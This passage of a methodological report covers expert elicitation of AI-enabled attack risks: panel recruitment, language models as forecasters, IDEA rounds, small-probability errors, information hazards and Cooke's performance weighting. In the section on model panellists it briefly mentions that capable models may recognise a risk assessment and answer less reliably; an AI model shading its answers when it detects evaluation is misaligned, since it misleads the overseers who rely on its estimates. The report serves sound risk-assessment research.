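An open call can reach capable people the organisers don't know of, but it also attracts people with strong opinions and free time. Invitations let organisers fill gaps in knowledge, but tend to bring in people who already know each other. The Great Barrier Reef study used both, along with recommendations, and found no clear difference in performance between the routes, although some brought in only a few people. Its organisers emailed 305 people to get 76 participants. Even an invited panel is therefore partly self-selected, and organisers should publish how many people declined and what kinds of work those people do.

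Payment can make a panel less dependent on people who feel strongly about the subject. Most people who dropped out of the Great Barrier Reef study had too much other work, and a fee might keep some busy specialists. A flat fee for time is simplest. Bonuses for accuracy suit questions that resolve within months, but they do little to improve forecasts of rare attacks. If no attack happens, squared-error scoring penalises a forecast of 1% by only 0.0001, so a forecaster has almost no financial reason to work out whether the probability is closer to 1% or 0.1%.

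Panel members may also have a stake in the answer. Jackson and colleagues warn that AI developers have strong commercial incentives to play down the risks from their systems. A biosecurity charity may find it easier to raise money if people think the risk is high. Excluding everyone with a stake would remove many of the people who know most about AI or biosecurity, so it seems better to publish members' interests and show how the result changes when those members are left out. The people running the elicitation should meet a stricter standard. Hanea and colleagues say that the analyst and facilitator should preferably have no stake in the decision.

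Classified knowledge is harder to deal with because an intelligence officer may know about a failed plot that would change everyone's estimates, but be unable to mention it. The other panellists must either trust an unexplained number or ignore it, which defeats the purpose of discussing reasons. Organisers can instead ask a separate panel of people with security clearance to answer the same questions. If the government agrees to publish their estimates without the reasons, readers can at least see whether people with secret evidence are more or less worried than the first panel.

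### Worried researchers and sceptical practitioners

The choice of panellists can determine the result. People who work full-time on AI-enabled biological risk may have chosen the job because they already thought the danger was serious, while people who looked into the subject and found it overblown probably work on something else. If organisers recruit only from the field, high estimates may partly reflect who joined it.

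No published study seems to have measured how large this effect is. The worried researchers may still be right, since good evidence may have persuaded them to enter the field. But their agreement supports a high estimate less strongly than it would if they had started with varied opinions.

Olvera, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, sees a similar bias in public discussion. She argues that the people who understand the risk best mostly work in laboratories, government agencies and national security, and seldom write about it publicly. Advocacy and policy organisations do write about it, and she thinks their incentives push them towards worst-case scenarios. This is her interpretation, not a measurement, and she also chose whom to interview, selecting biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience.

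Those practitioners start by asking why biological attacks are so rare. They think it is partly because biological weapons are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. Attackers can't control when or where an infection spreads, and may harm their own side. Olvera argues that a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable for almost any goal. AI may make biological weapons somewhat easier to develop, but it also makes those alternatives easier, so an attacker's choice may not change.

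Skill without motive doesn't produce attacks either. The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people to doctoral level in biology and biomedicine each year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks have remained extremely rare. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people never become terrorists because they're "busy".

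Worried researchers instead conclude from the same facts that if attacks are rare because few people have both the skill and the desire to kill, a tool that gives everyone the skill removes one of the two barriers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that many people of average ability want to cause mass harm and that one will eventually succeed if AI makes it easy.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, told Transformer that getting one synthesised answer from a chatbot is starkly different from trying to find the pieces yourself, whereas sceptics used to say that chatbots only repeat what a search engine can find. He also said that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory side, which most tests cover. If AI also helps with planning and organisation, those tests could miss part of the danger.

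The two camps disagree mostly about motive. A large increase in skill would cause few extra biological attacks if nearly everyone who wants mass casualties would still choose another weapon, but it could be disastrous if some people want a biological weapon and lack only the skill. The sceptical argument is more convincing for attackers with a practical aim, who need control over the result, than for those who only want to kill as many people as possible. Olvera also accepts that the calculation could change if automated laboratories reduce the skill required or economic upheaval creates more people who want to do harm. A laboratory biologist has no special knowledge of how likely these changes are, so neither camp can settle the question alone.

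### Quotas, subgroups and adversarial pairing

Suppose half the experts in a field put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.1% and the other half put it at 2%. An organiser picks eight of them at random and reports the median. One side will have a majority 73% of the time, and the median will then be that side's estimate. Two equally careful organisers could therefore publish results that differ twentyfold because of who happened to be on the panel.

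Quotas make this less likely. An organiser might reserve two places for each of the five kinds of knowledge and require that at least half the panel has never worked for an AI safety organisation. Quotas based on opinion are riskier, because an organiser who insists on four worried members and four sceptics gives both views equal weight, even if nine-tenths of qualified people hold one of them. It is safer to set quotas by profession and ask members for their general opinion of the risk before they see any evidence.

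Organisers can then report each group's answers separately, which is most useful when the groups disagree. In FRI's LEAP survey, for example, experts and superforecasters thought a smaller AI disaster by 2050 about twice as likely as the public did. One combined median would have hidden this difference and depended on how many people from each group took part. Separate figures let readers who distrust one group see what the others think, though a subgroup of three people is weak evidence of what its profession thinks.

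Adversarial pairing goes further by having opponents work on their disagreement together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts with opposing views discussed the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. A panel on biological weapons could pair a worried researcher with a sceptical practitioner and ask them to name a finding that would change both their estimates. They might choose a trial of novices in a laboratory, or evidence about what past attackers wanted. Even if neither changes their estimate, the organisers learn which evidence to collect next.

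### What superforecasters add and lack

Including superforecasters somewhat reduces these selection effects, because most have not built a career on a view about whether AI-enabled weapons are dangerous. They are also used to expressing uncertainty in numbers, which many specialists rarely have to do.

But superforecasters may not know enough to notice when a technical argument is wrong. If a biologist says that one step in a process takes years to master, a superforecaster can compare it with other skills but may have to take the claim on trust. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that good generalists could compete with specialists on some questions, but were unsure whether this holds for technical questions about AI, such as how much a given capability would help an attacker with a particular step.

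A superforecaster's record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a few months or years and concern more ordinary events. Superforecasters are a useful check on specialists, but there isn't enough evidence to justify replacing specialists with them or giving their answers extra weight on rare attacks. Organisers can at least compare the two groups on questions that do resolve, such as the result of a laboratory trial.

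### Language models as panellists

Some organisers now also ask AI systems for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by language models. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with at most one per model family. At its launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The dashboard reports each model's forecast and the unweighted median.

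The models' median for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was higher than the LEAP experts' answer to a similar question:

| Deadline | AIRO median | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AIRO also forecasts harm from human-caused epidemics, but an outcome can qualify based on deaths, illness or economic damage, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in losses.

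Models have practical advantages over human panels. They can answer hundreds of versions of a question, and organisers can repeat the exercise whenever there is news. FRI also asks them to assume different rates of AI progress, which few human panels would have the patience to do every month. When each model assumed that AI capability in six months would be at the upper quartile of its own forecast, its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

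Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), working with the AI risk research organisation SaferAI, sought estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine human experts took part in a two-round Delphi study of one kind of attack. Because human elicitation is hard to scale, the team also produced estimates with a simulated Delphi, in which language models played experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

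The simulated experts gave similar answers to the humans on probabilities, such as the chance that a step in an attack succeeds. They differed more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and often estimated much less uplift from AI. They also gave a lower total risk and expressed less uncertainty, and both gaps were larger for more capable AI. This is worrying because forecasters most need help with capabilities that don't exist yet. The study doesn't show whether the humans or the models were more accurate, and it concerned cyberattacks, on which there is far more data than on biological weapons.

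The best evidence that models forecast well comes from ForecastBench, a test that FRI runs on questions whose answers later become known. FRI says that an AI model reached parity with superforecasters on it in July 2026, which is a reason to take the models' forecasts seriously on ordinary questions. But Jackson and colleagues point out that ForecastBench had not targeted the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

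Models may also make the same mistakes as each other. They learn from much of the same public text, and models from the same company may share training methods. Two of AIRO's four models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, the four would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula above. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation on questions like these. Giving one model ten personalities would probably help even less, because every personality draws on the same training.

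If Olvera is right that the best-informed people seldom publish, models will also have learned mostly from the people who do. That could make their risk estimates too high, which would fit AIRO's results. But SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates than its human ones, so the bias isn't always upward. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular. More capable models may recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment, which could make their answers less reliable.

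Models are still useful on a panel if organisers keep the models' estimates separate. Organisers can use them to find arguments that the humans have missed, or to see which assumptions change an estimate most. The models' estimates should not count towards the human median, since an organiser can add any number of simulated experts at almost no cost. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust a model's estimate less than a human expert's, even when the model is at least as accurate.

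## Running the elicitation rounds

In the IDEA protocol, experts answer privately, see everyone's anonymous answers, discuss them and then answer privately again. Hemming and colleagues' practical guide to the protocol is meant for conservation scientists, who estimate quantities such as the number of starfish on a reef. Most of its advice also suits a panel on AI-enabled attacks. But some of it doesn't work when probabilities are very small, and one question it suggests for the discussion could lead experts to describe how an attack might succeed.

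Organisers can allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for one panel to answer up to 20 or 30 questions. They can also work much faster. In their cyberattack pilot, Murray and colleagues gave experts 15 minutes per question, with seven and a half to read the material and make a first estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half for a final answer. Fifteen minutes is very little time to estimate a probability that might be 0.1% or 0.01%.

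### Briefing and practice

The organisers begin with a meeting, often online, where they explain the study's purpose and go through the questions. From then until the discussion, panel members may consult anyone except each other.

The organisers also prepare an evidence pack. Hemming and colleagues advise sending background data only after the first estimates, because people's estimates tend to stay too close to numbers they have already seen, even irrelevant ones. A panel on AI-enabled attacks can't follow this advice completely, because a terrorism researcher who last used a chatbot in 2024 would make a poor first estimate without knowing what current models can do. A reasonable compromise is to send definitions and recent test results at the start and hold back other people's probability estimates until the discussion.

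The cyberattack pilot shows why organisers should hold back those estimates in particular. Murray and colleagues showed their experts the 25% baseline before asking for the attackers' chance of success with a language model. The answers, 30–35%, may have stayed close to the baseline because the models helped only a little, or because the experts had just seen it. Organisers could find out which by giving half the panel no baseline and asking those experts for both probabilities.

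Next, experts answer practice questions in the same format. Questions about weather or sport avoid arguments about the subject, but some practitioners think questions from the panel's own field engage experts better. Hanea and colleagues know of no formal study that compares the two, and the only evidence they cite that training and feedback are effective comes from undergraduates. If the panel will be forecasting rare attacks, some practice questions should have very small answers, whatever their subject. Estimating the share of births that are quadruplets gives practice in telling 0.1% from 0.01%, unlike estimating the chance of rain tomorrow.

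### The four-step question

For each quantity, experts answer four questions in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The range comes first because experts who start with a best guess may anchor on it and set their limits too close to it. Thinking about both extremes should also remind them of evidence on each side, which could improve the best guess. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage useless limits such as 0% and 100%. Confidence starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is probably outside their range, which is rarely what they believe.

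The evidence for asking for the best guess last is weak. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 550 people recruited online, who gave their best guess either before or after the range. Giving it last made a statistically significant difference in only one of nine comparisons. Across all three experiments the benefit was small, with the average error falling from about 22 percentage points to 20. The order had no detectable effect on the width of the ranges or how often they contained the truth. The participants were members of the public answering general questions, so experts might benefit more or less. But the order adds no work if the organisers want a range anyway, so they may as well keep it.

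Letting experts choose their own confidence level has better support. People usually make their ranges too narrow when researchers ask for 90% confidence. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, who found less overconfidence when experts stated their own confidence and an analyst adjusted the ranges afterwards. But this doesn't eliminate overconfidence. After Mandel and colleagues converted their participants' ranges to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth only 62–67% of the time.

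The fourth question makes sense for a quantity, such as the share of attempted attacks that succeed, but not for a single event. If an expert gives a 2% chance of an attack by 2031, nobody can ever observe a true probability to check against her range. For single events, IDEA therefore asks only for the lowest, highest and best estimates. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for the lowest and highest estimates because this may prompt experts to consider reasons on both sides. They recommend using only the best estimate in later calculations. They accept that nobody has properly tested this benefit, and users of the Classical Model advise against asking for lowest and highest estimates for single events.

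Organisers also need to define "best guess", which IDEA leaves open. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adopts IDEA for a method intended to cover biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, and asks experts for the most likely value. For small probabilities, the most likely value can be far from the average. Suppose an expert's uncertainty about a success rate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 0.3% and a 90% credible interval from about 0.04% to 2.2%. Her most likely value is about 0.07%, and her average is about 0.6%. An analyst needs the average, which is about nine times as high, to calculate the expected number of successful attacks.

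### Putting every range on the same scale

Experts can't easily compare one person's 60% range with another's 90% range, so the analyst converts them all to the same confidence level, usually 80% or 90%. If *L*, *B* and *U* are the lowest, best and highest estimates, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the level the analyst wants, then Hemming and colleagues use these formulas:

lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

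upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Here is an invented example. An expert estimates what percentage of attempted biological attacks would kill at least 50 people. Her best guess is 0.3%, her range is 0.05% to 1%, and she is 60% confident in it. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side by 90/60, or 1.5:

lower limit = 0.3 − 0.25 × 1.5 = −0.075%

upper limit = 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35%

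A success rate can't be negative, so Hemming and colleagues would cut the range off at zero, but the expert never suggested that the rate might be zero. When an analyst converts from 60% to 90% confidence, this problem arises whenever the lowest estimate is less than a third of the best guess. That will happen often with rare attacks, because experts may be unsure of the answer by a factor of ten or more.

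It is better to stretch the range on a logarithmic scale, which uses ratios instead of differences:

lower limit = 0.3 × (0.05/0.3)^1.5 ≈ 0.02%

upper limit = 0.3 × (1/0.3)^1.5 ≈ 1.8%

The lower limit is now always above zero. But multiplying by 1.5 is still only a convenient rule. If the expert's uncertainty on each side of her best guess followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, her 90% range would be wider, about 0.009% to 3.2%. Hemming and colleagues use the converted ranges mainly to help experts compare answers, and tell experts to change any that don't reflect what they believe. The analyst should therefore send the expert both ranges and ask whether she accepts the new one.

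### Anonymous feedback and discussion

Before sharing the answers, the analyst looks for slips, such as a best guess outside the range, and asks the expert what they meant. In the first two experiments by Mandel and colleagues, about a quarter of the answer sets were incomplete or illogical. The share fell to 11% in the third experiment, where the researchers put the task first and added reminders about which number should be higher.

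The experts then receive a chart of everyone's estimates under code names. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers who run rare-disease trials, recommends anonymous charts so that seniority and reputation have less influence. For rare attacks, the chart also needs a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis from 0% to 5%, answers of 0.01% and 0.1% almost overlap, although one is ten times the other.

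A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks for the reasons behind them. In the Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming and colleagues did this by email, circulating anonymous comments every day for ten days. One participant had estimated that divers would count an average of 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey, but realised during the discussion that this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. Another lowered an estimate after learning that the reef was further south than they had thought.

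One such answer can badly distort an average. In the practical guide's example, everyone in a group except one person answered the starfish question with 0.5 or fewer, but that person's answer pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

Each expert then submits a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the answers of those who completed both rounds. The panel reviews the result before publication. In the reef study, 45 of the 58 people who stayed for the second round changed at least one answer.

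### When discussion helps

Delphi, IDEA and SHELF differ most in how much the experts talk to each other and what they produce at the end:

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Private | Private | Private |
| Contact between experts | Anonymous feedback, with little or no live discussion | Moderated discussion, live or in writing | Extensive discussion with a facilitator |
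| Final step | Further private rounds, often until answers settle | One more private round, then a formula combines the answers | The group agrees on one distribution |

Discussion helps most when someone has misunderstood the question or knows something the others don't. Hanea and colleagues report that in several IDEA studies, people stayed close to their first estimates unless they heard a good reason to change them, and discussion usually improved the group's answer. These studies used questions with known answers, so they don't show that discussion improves forecasts of rare attacks.

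Discussion also makes experts less independent. Suppose the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.2 before they talk and 0.6 afterwards (both numbers are invented). By the formula in the section on panel size, a panel of ten would be equivalent to 3.6 independent experts before the discussion and 1.6 after it. Each expert's typical error would then have to fall by about a third to keep the panel's average as accurate as before.

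If estimates converge after discussion, the experts may have learned from each other, or they may have followed the most confident speaker. The second possibility is easy to miss because estimates usually look more convincing when they are closer together. Asking everyone who changes an answer to explain why helps distinguish the two. Publishing the first-round estimates alongside the second lets readers see how much of the agreement came from the discussion.

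An anonymous written discussion, like the one in the reef study, has many of the benefits of a meeting, with less pressure from senior colleagues. But experts may pay less attention to emails than to a meeting, and some arguments will remain unsettled.

No large experiment has compared the three protocols directly. Hanea and colleagues describe one early test in which a SHELF group did better than its members' first estimates, but the test involved only three experts.

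SHELF has a particular disadvantage for rare attacks. If half the panel puts the probability at 0.01% and the other half at 1%, an agreed distribution centred on 0.1% represents nobody's view, and a government that sees only this distribution won't know that the experts were deeply divided. Later versions of SHELF allow an average when the group can't agree, but this can hide the division too. IDEA seems the better choice because it records everyone's final answer, though it hasn't been shown to be more accurate.

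### Mistakes with very small numbers

People judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it, and a detailed story makes an attack easy to picture. But each thing that has to go right makes the story less likely. If an attack needs five things to go right, each with a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. An expert who remembers the story but doesn't do the multiplication could easily say 5%. The facilitator can ask experts to write down why the attack might not happen, and remind them that attackers may have other routes to the same result.

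Experts may also treat 1% as the smallest number worth writing down. Suppose ten experts all believe the chance is 0.05%, but two of them round it up to 1%. The panel's average becomes 0.24%, almost five times too high, although its median stays at 0.05%. A form that accepts only whole percentages makes this worse, because every expert must choose between 0% and 1%.

Units cause even larger mistakes. Experts can easily type 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and Hemming and colleagues often see people enter a proportion where the form asks for a percentage. An expert who means 0.1% might type it as the proportion 0.001, which the form would record as 0.001%, a hundred times too low. An automatic check for impossible answers wouldn't catch this, since 0.001% is possible. The form should therefore restate each answer as a frequency, such as "1 in 100,000", and ask the expert to confirm it.

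### Formats that may help

Organisers can write the same small probability in several ways:

| Percentage | Frequency | Odds against | Roughly as likely as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 in 10,000 | 99 to 1 | 7 heads in a row |
| 0.1% | 10 in 10,000 | 999 to 1 | 10 heads in a row |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 to 1 | 13 heads in a row |

Questions that ask for frequencies have the best support. Hemming and colleagues recommend them wherever possible because they leave less room for misunderstanding. Organisers can ask how many of 10,000 attempted attacks would succeed, rather than what percentage. They should use 10,000 throughout, so that experts only have to compare the counts. For a single event, they can ask experts to imagine 10,000 futures that start from today's world and estimate how many would include the event. This format makes small probabilities easier to handle, but the answer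 is still a degree of belief, since nobody can count those futures.

Odds also make small probabilities easier to tell apart, but some experts may confuse odds for an event with odds against it. Evidence that odds improve experts' estimates is hard to find, and Hanea and colleagues still list the best question format as an open problem.

Experts can check whether a probability matches what they believe by comparing it with a known risk. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that the most dangerous aircraft failures must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. If an expert thinks an attack next year is much more likely than such a failure in a year of flying, an estimate of 0.0001% (one in a million) is too low to match that belief. But a real disaster can also anchor experts' estimates, so coin tosses are a safer comparison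 during the first round. Organisers can introduce real risks afterwards as a check.

Asking several related questions may be more useful than changing the format of one. If an expert gives 0.2% to an attack that kills at least 50 people and 0.5% to one that kills at least 10,000, they have made a mistake, because any attack that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 50. Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers collected four related probabilities and adjusted them to follow the rules of probability. This improved accuracy more than three times as much, in standardised terms, as asking for the range first. On a panel, the analyst can show experts any contradictions and let them decide which answer to change.

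### Reasons that nobody should write down

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Elicitation can create such hazards because experts have to explain their estimates. If a biologist thinks an attack is likely, the most convincing explanation may be a detailed account of how it could succeed. Experts may also combine what they know during a discussion and produce information that none of them had alone.

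Hemming and colleagues suggest starting the discussion by asking, "What could occur that would lead the estimates to be high (or low)?" On a panel about biological weapons, an honest answer might amount to a plan for an attack.

The facilitator can ask which part of the estimate an expert disagrees with, and by how much, without asking how an attacker might get past a technical obstacle. The panel can still discuss how many people want to carry out attacks or whether a published trial is reliable. Before the meeting, the organisers should turn off recordings and automatic transcripts, tell experts to raise technical worries privately, and decide who can stop a discussion. They also need to limit experts' usual freedom to consult people outside the panel.

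For the most sensitive questions, organisers can skip the discussion and the written reasons. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used one-off surveys for its questions about pathogens that cause catastrophe or extinction. The median biorisk expert gave extinction from an engineered pathogen a probability a hundred times as high as the median superforecaster did, and there are no written reasons to explain the gap.

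If organisers do collect experts' reasons, someone with the right technical knowledge should read them before publication and remove anything dangerous. This review doesn't protect what experts have already told each other or emailed, so organisers should also limit who can see the originals and set a date for deleting them. Hemming and colleagues recommend encrypted folders and a maximum storage time to protect experts' privacy.

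All these restrictions make mistakes harder to find. Without a discussion, the 60 that should have been 0.6 might have gone unnoticed. The restrictions can also prevent a panel from settling the disagreements that matter most. For example, the two biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed disagreed mostly about one technical step, and a panel that can't discuss that step can only report both numbers.

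A few vetted specialists could read the full reasons behind the estimates in private and tell the organisers which estimates depend on a factual error, without repeating the details. The organisers could then publish how many errors the specialists found and how many passages they removed. Readers would still have to trust the specialists, and nobody seems to have tested whether a private review finds as many mistakes as an open discussion.

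## Scoring the experts and combining their estimates

After the final round, the organisers may have estimates that differ a thousandfold, and they need a rule for combining them. The simplest rules weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who did well on seed questions, and it usually beats equal weighting in tests on questions with known answers. Nobody can run that test for rare attacks, so the organisers have to decide how much weight to give performance on the seed questions.

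### Scoring an expert on seed questions

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. Each expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of *N* seed questions. If she answers 200, 500 and 2,000 to a question about the number of cases of a disease, she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is at most 200, a 50% chance that it is at most 500 and a 95% chance that it is at most 2,000. Her three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the bins in the proportions

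*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst counts how many true values fell into each bin and divides by *N* to get the observed shares, *s*. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least

2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

where an empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The sum is zero if the observed shares match *p* exactly, and it grows as they move apart. Roughly speaking, the score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

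Here are three invented experts who each answered ten seed questions:

| Expert | True values in the four bins | Inside the 90% range | 2*N* × sum | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| C | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 2 of 10 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

A 90% range should miss about one time in ten, so Expert A's ranges were slightly too wide. The best possible score on ten questions is about 0.83, for bin counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Expert B missed four times and Expert C eight times. C's score was about 20,000 times lower than B's because each extra miss makes it much less plausible that the expert was just unlucky.

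Gaps this large between experts' scores are normal. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. The best expert's calibration score was, on geometric average, 890,000 times the worst expert's.

The method scores the whole set of answers because scoring each answer separately and adding up the results can miss an obvious failure. In Colson and Cooke's example, an expert says a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Under a rule such as the Brier score, which squares the error of each forecast, she gets the same total whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100 heads. Comparing the expected and observed shares of heads would reveal a problem with her forecasts in the second case.

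### From scores to weights

An expert could get a decent calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst spreads the expert's probability evenly within each bin. The analyst then compares this with a flat distribution over a range that includes everyone's percentiles and the true value, plus a margin at each end. If *r*ᵢ is the share of that range that lies in bin *i*, the expert's information score for the question is

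Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ).

On a range from 0 to 100, an expert whose percentile estimates are 10, 30 and 50 scores 0.58. An expert whose estimates are 20, 30 and 40, an interval half as wide, scores 1.16. For quantities that could vary by several powers of ten, the analyst does the same calculation on a logarithmic scale.

An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her average information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. Without the cut-off, the rule would not guarantee that an expert gets her best long-run score by stating the percentiles she really believes. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined panel the highest score on the seed questions.

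Suppose Experts A, B and C have information scores of 0.5, 1 and 2. Before any cut-off, A gets 73% of the weight, B gets 27% and C gets about 0.003%. C's ranges are much narrower than A's, which multiplies C's weight by four relative to A's, but C's poor calibration divides it by about 100,000.

Suppose A, B and C put the yearly chance of a biological attack at 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Their unweighted average is about 2%, but the weighted average is 0.34%, six times lower, because C's estimate gets almost no weight. C's overconfidence on the seed questions is a good reason to distrust C's narrow ranges, but it doesn't show whether 5% is too high or too low.

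The best cut-off often excludes experts with good scores too. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the most commonly used version of the weights produced the same scores as the best single expert, so a government that pays for a panel of ten may unexpectedly receive one person's opinion. Cooke says the excluded experts are left out because a smaller group already captures what they contributed, not because the method rejects them.

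### Do the weights improve estimates?

The easiest test is to score the performance-weighted and unweighted combinations on the same seed questions that set the weights, but this favors the performance-weighted combination. Colson and Cooke found that the performance-weighted combination had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 32 of the 33 studies, and that its score was typically more than three times as high.

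It is fairer to set the weights using some of the seeds and score the result on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for every split that used about 80% of the seeds to set the weights. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about 0.1% of the time if the two methods were equally good. But the typical advantage fell from 3.4 times to 1.4 times.

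Two other reviews give similar results. Colson and Cooke describe a 2014 analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, who tested every division of the seeds in 62 studies and found that performance weights did better in 45. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the newer set to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

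Performance weights do better in these tests because they give narrower ranges, although those ranges are slightly less reliable. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-back seeds was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so both results are good. Cooke and colleagues consider the small loss of calibration acceptable given the large gain in information, and for most engineering questions it probably is. But equal weights look at least as good for a health ministry planning for an attack, which may care more about whether the range contains the truth than about how narrow it is.

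Performance weights can also fail badly in a particular study. In a study of the effectiveness of surgical procedures, they scored 0.61 on the seed questions used to set the weights, compared with 0.36 for equal weights. On held-back seed questions, they scored less than half as much as equal weights.

Two of the 33 studies were on related subjects. Twelve experts took part in a study for a British health agency on the effects of biological agents that terrorists might use, and performance weights did about twice as well as equal weights on held-back seeds. Seven experts took part in a study on terrorism, and performance weights did about a third better than equal weights. The expert with the best combined score in the terrorism study had a calibration score of only 0.02. These studies show that organisers can find seeds for both subjects, but two studies can't show that terrorism is harder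 to judge than biology.

### The critics and the replies

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights would work on new questions. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. In his preliminary sample of 14 studies, performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same approach to more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference across 40. On this evidence, equal weights are nearly as good and take much less work, because nobody has to write and check seed questions.

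Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. They imagine two experts who forecast coin tosses. One always gives heads an 80% chance and the other always gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out a tail, the expert who favours heads has done better on the other nine tosses and gets four times the other's weight. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests that forecast on the omitted tail. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%. Over ten tosses, the weighted forecast looks about a hundred times worse than it should.

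Cooke also found that Lin and Cheng's figures often differed from the published results for the same studies. For a study of space debris, for example, they gave the weighted panel a combined score of 0.000006, while the published score was 0.25. In six of the 28 cases, Cooke couldn't tell which study they meant. Eggstaff's program also contained errors, though Colson and Cooke say these affected only a few cases and that they used a corrected version.

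Another objection is that seed questions may not measure the kind of expertise that matters. Bolger and Rowe published a critical evaluation of the Classical Model, and a reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that their evaluation made no use of the large public record of expert performance. That complaint is fair if the question is whether the weights work on other seed questions. But the public record also consists of answers to seed questions, so it doesn't answer the objection about what those questions measure.

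The replies to Clemen and to Lin and Cheng are persuasive, and performance weights probably have a real advantage on questions similar to the seeds. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both recent reviews, so checks by people with no stake in it would be valuable. He and his colleagues have made the data public, which makes such checks possible.

### Finding seeds for AI-enabled attacks

A good seed is a question from the panel's field whose answer the experts don't know and can't look up. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked 48 experts on foodborne illness how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

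Cooke and colleagues advise organisers to start by imagining an experiment that would answer the main question if anyone could carry it out. This often brings to mind similar measurements that somebody has made but not yet published. For AI-enabled attacks, the likeliest sources are these:

| Source | Possible seed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | The score of a forthcoming model on a biology test | Whether a higher score helps an attacker |
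| Laboratory trials | The percentage of novices who finish a harmless task with an AI system's help | Motive, secrecy and work outside the laboratory |
| Outbreak statistics | The number of cases of a disease that a country will report next year | Deliberate attacks |
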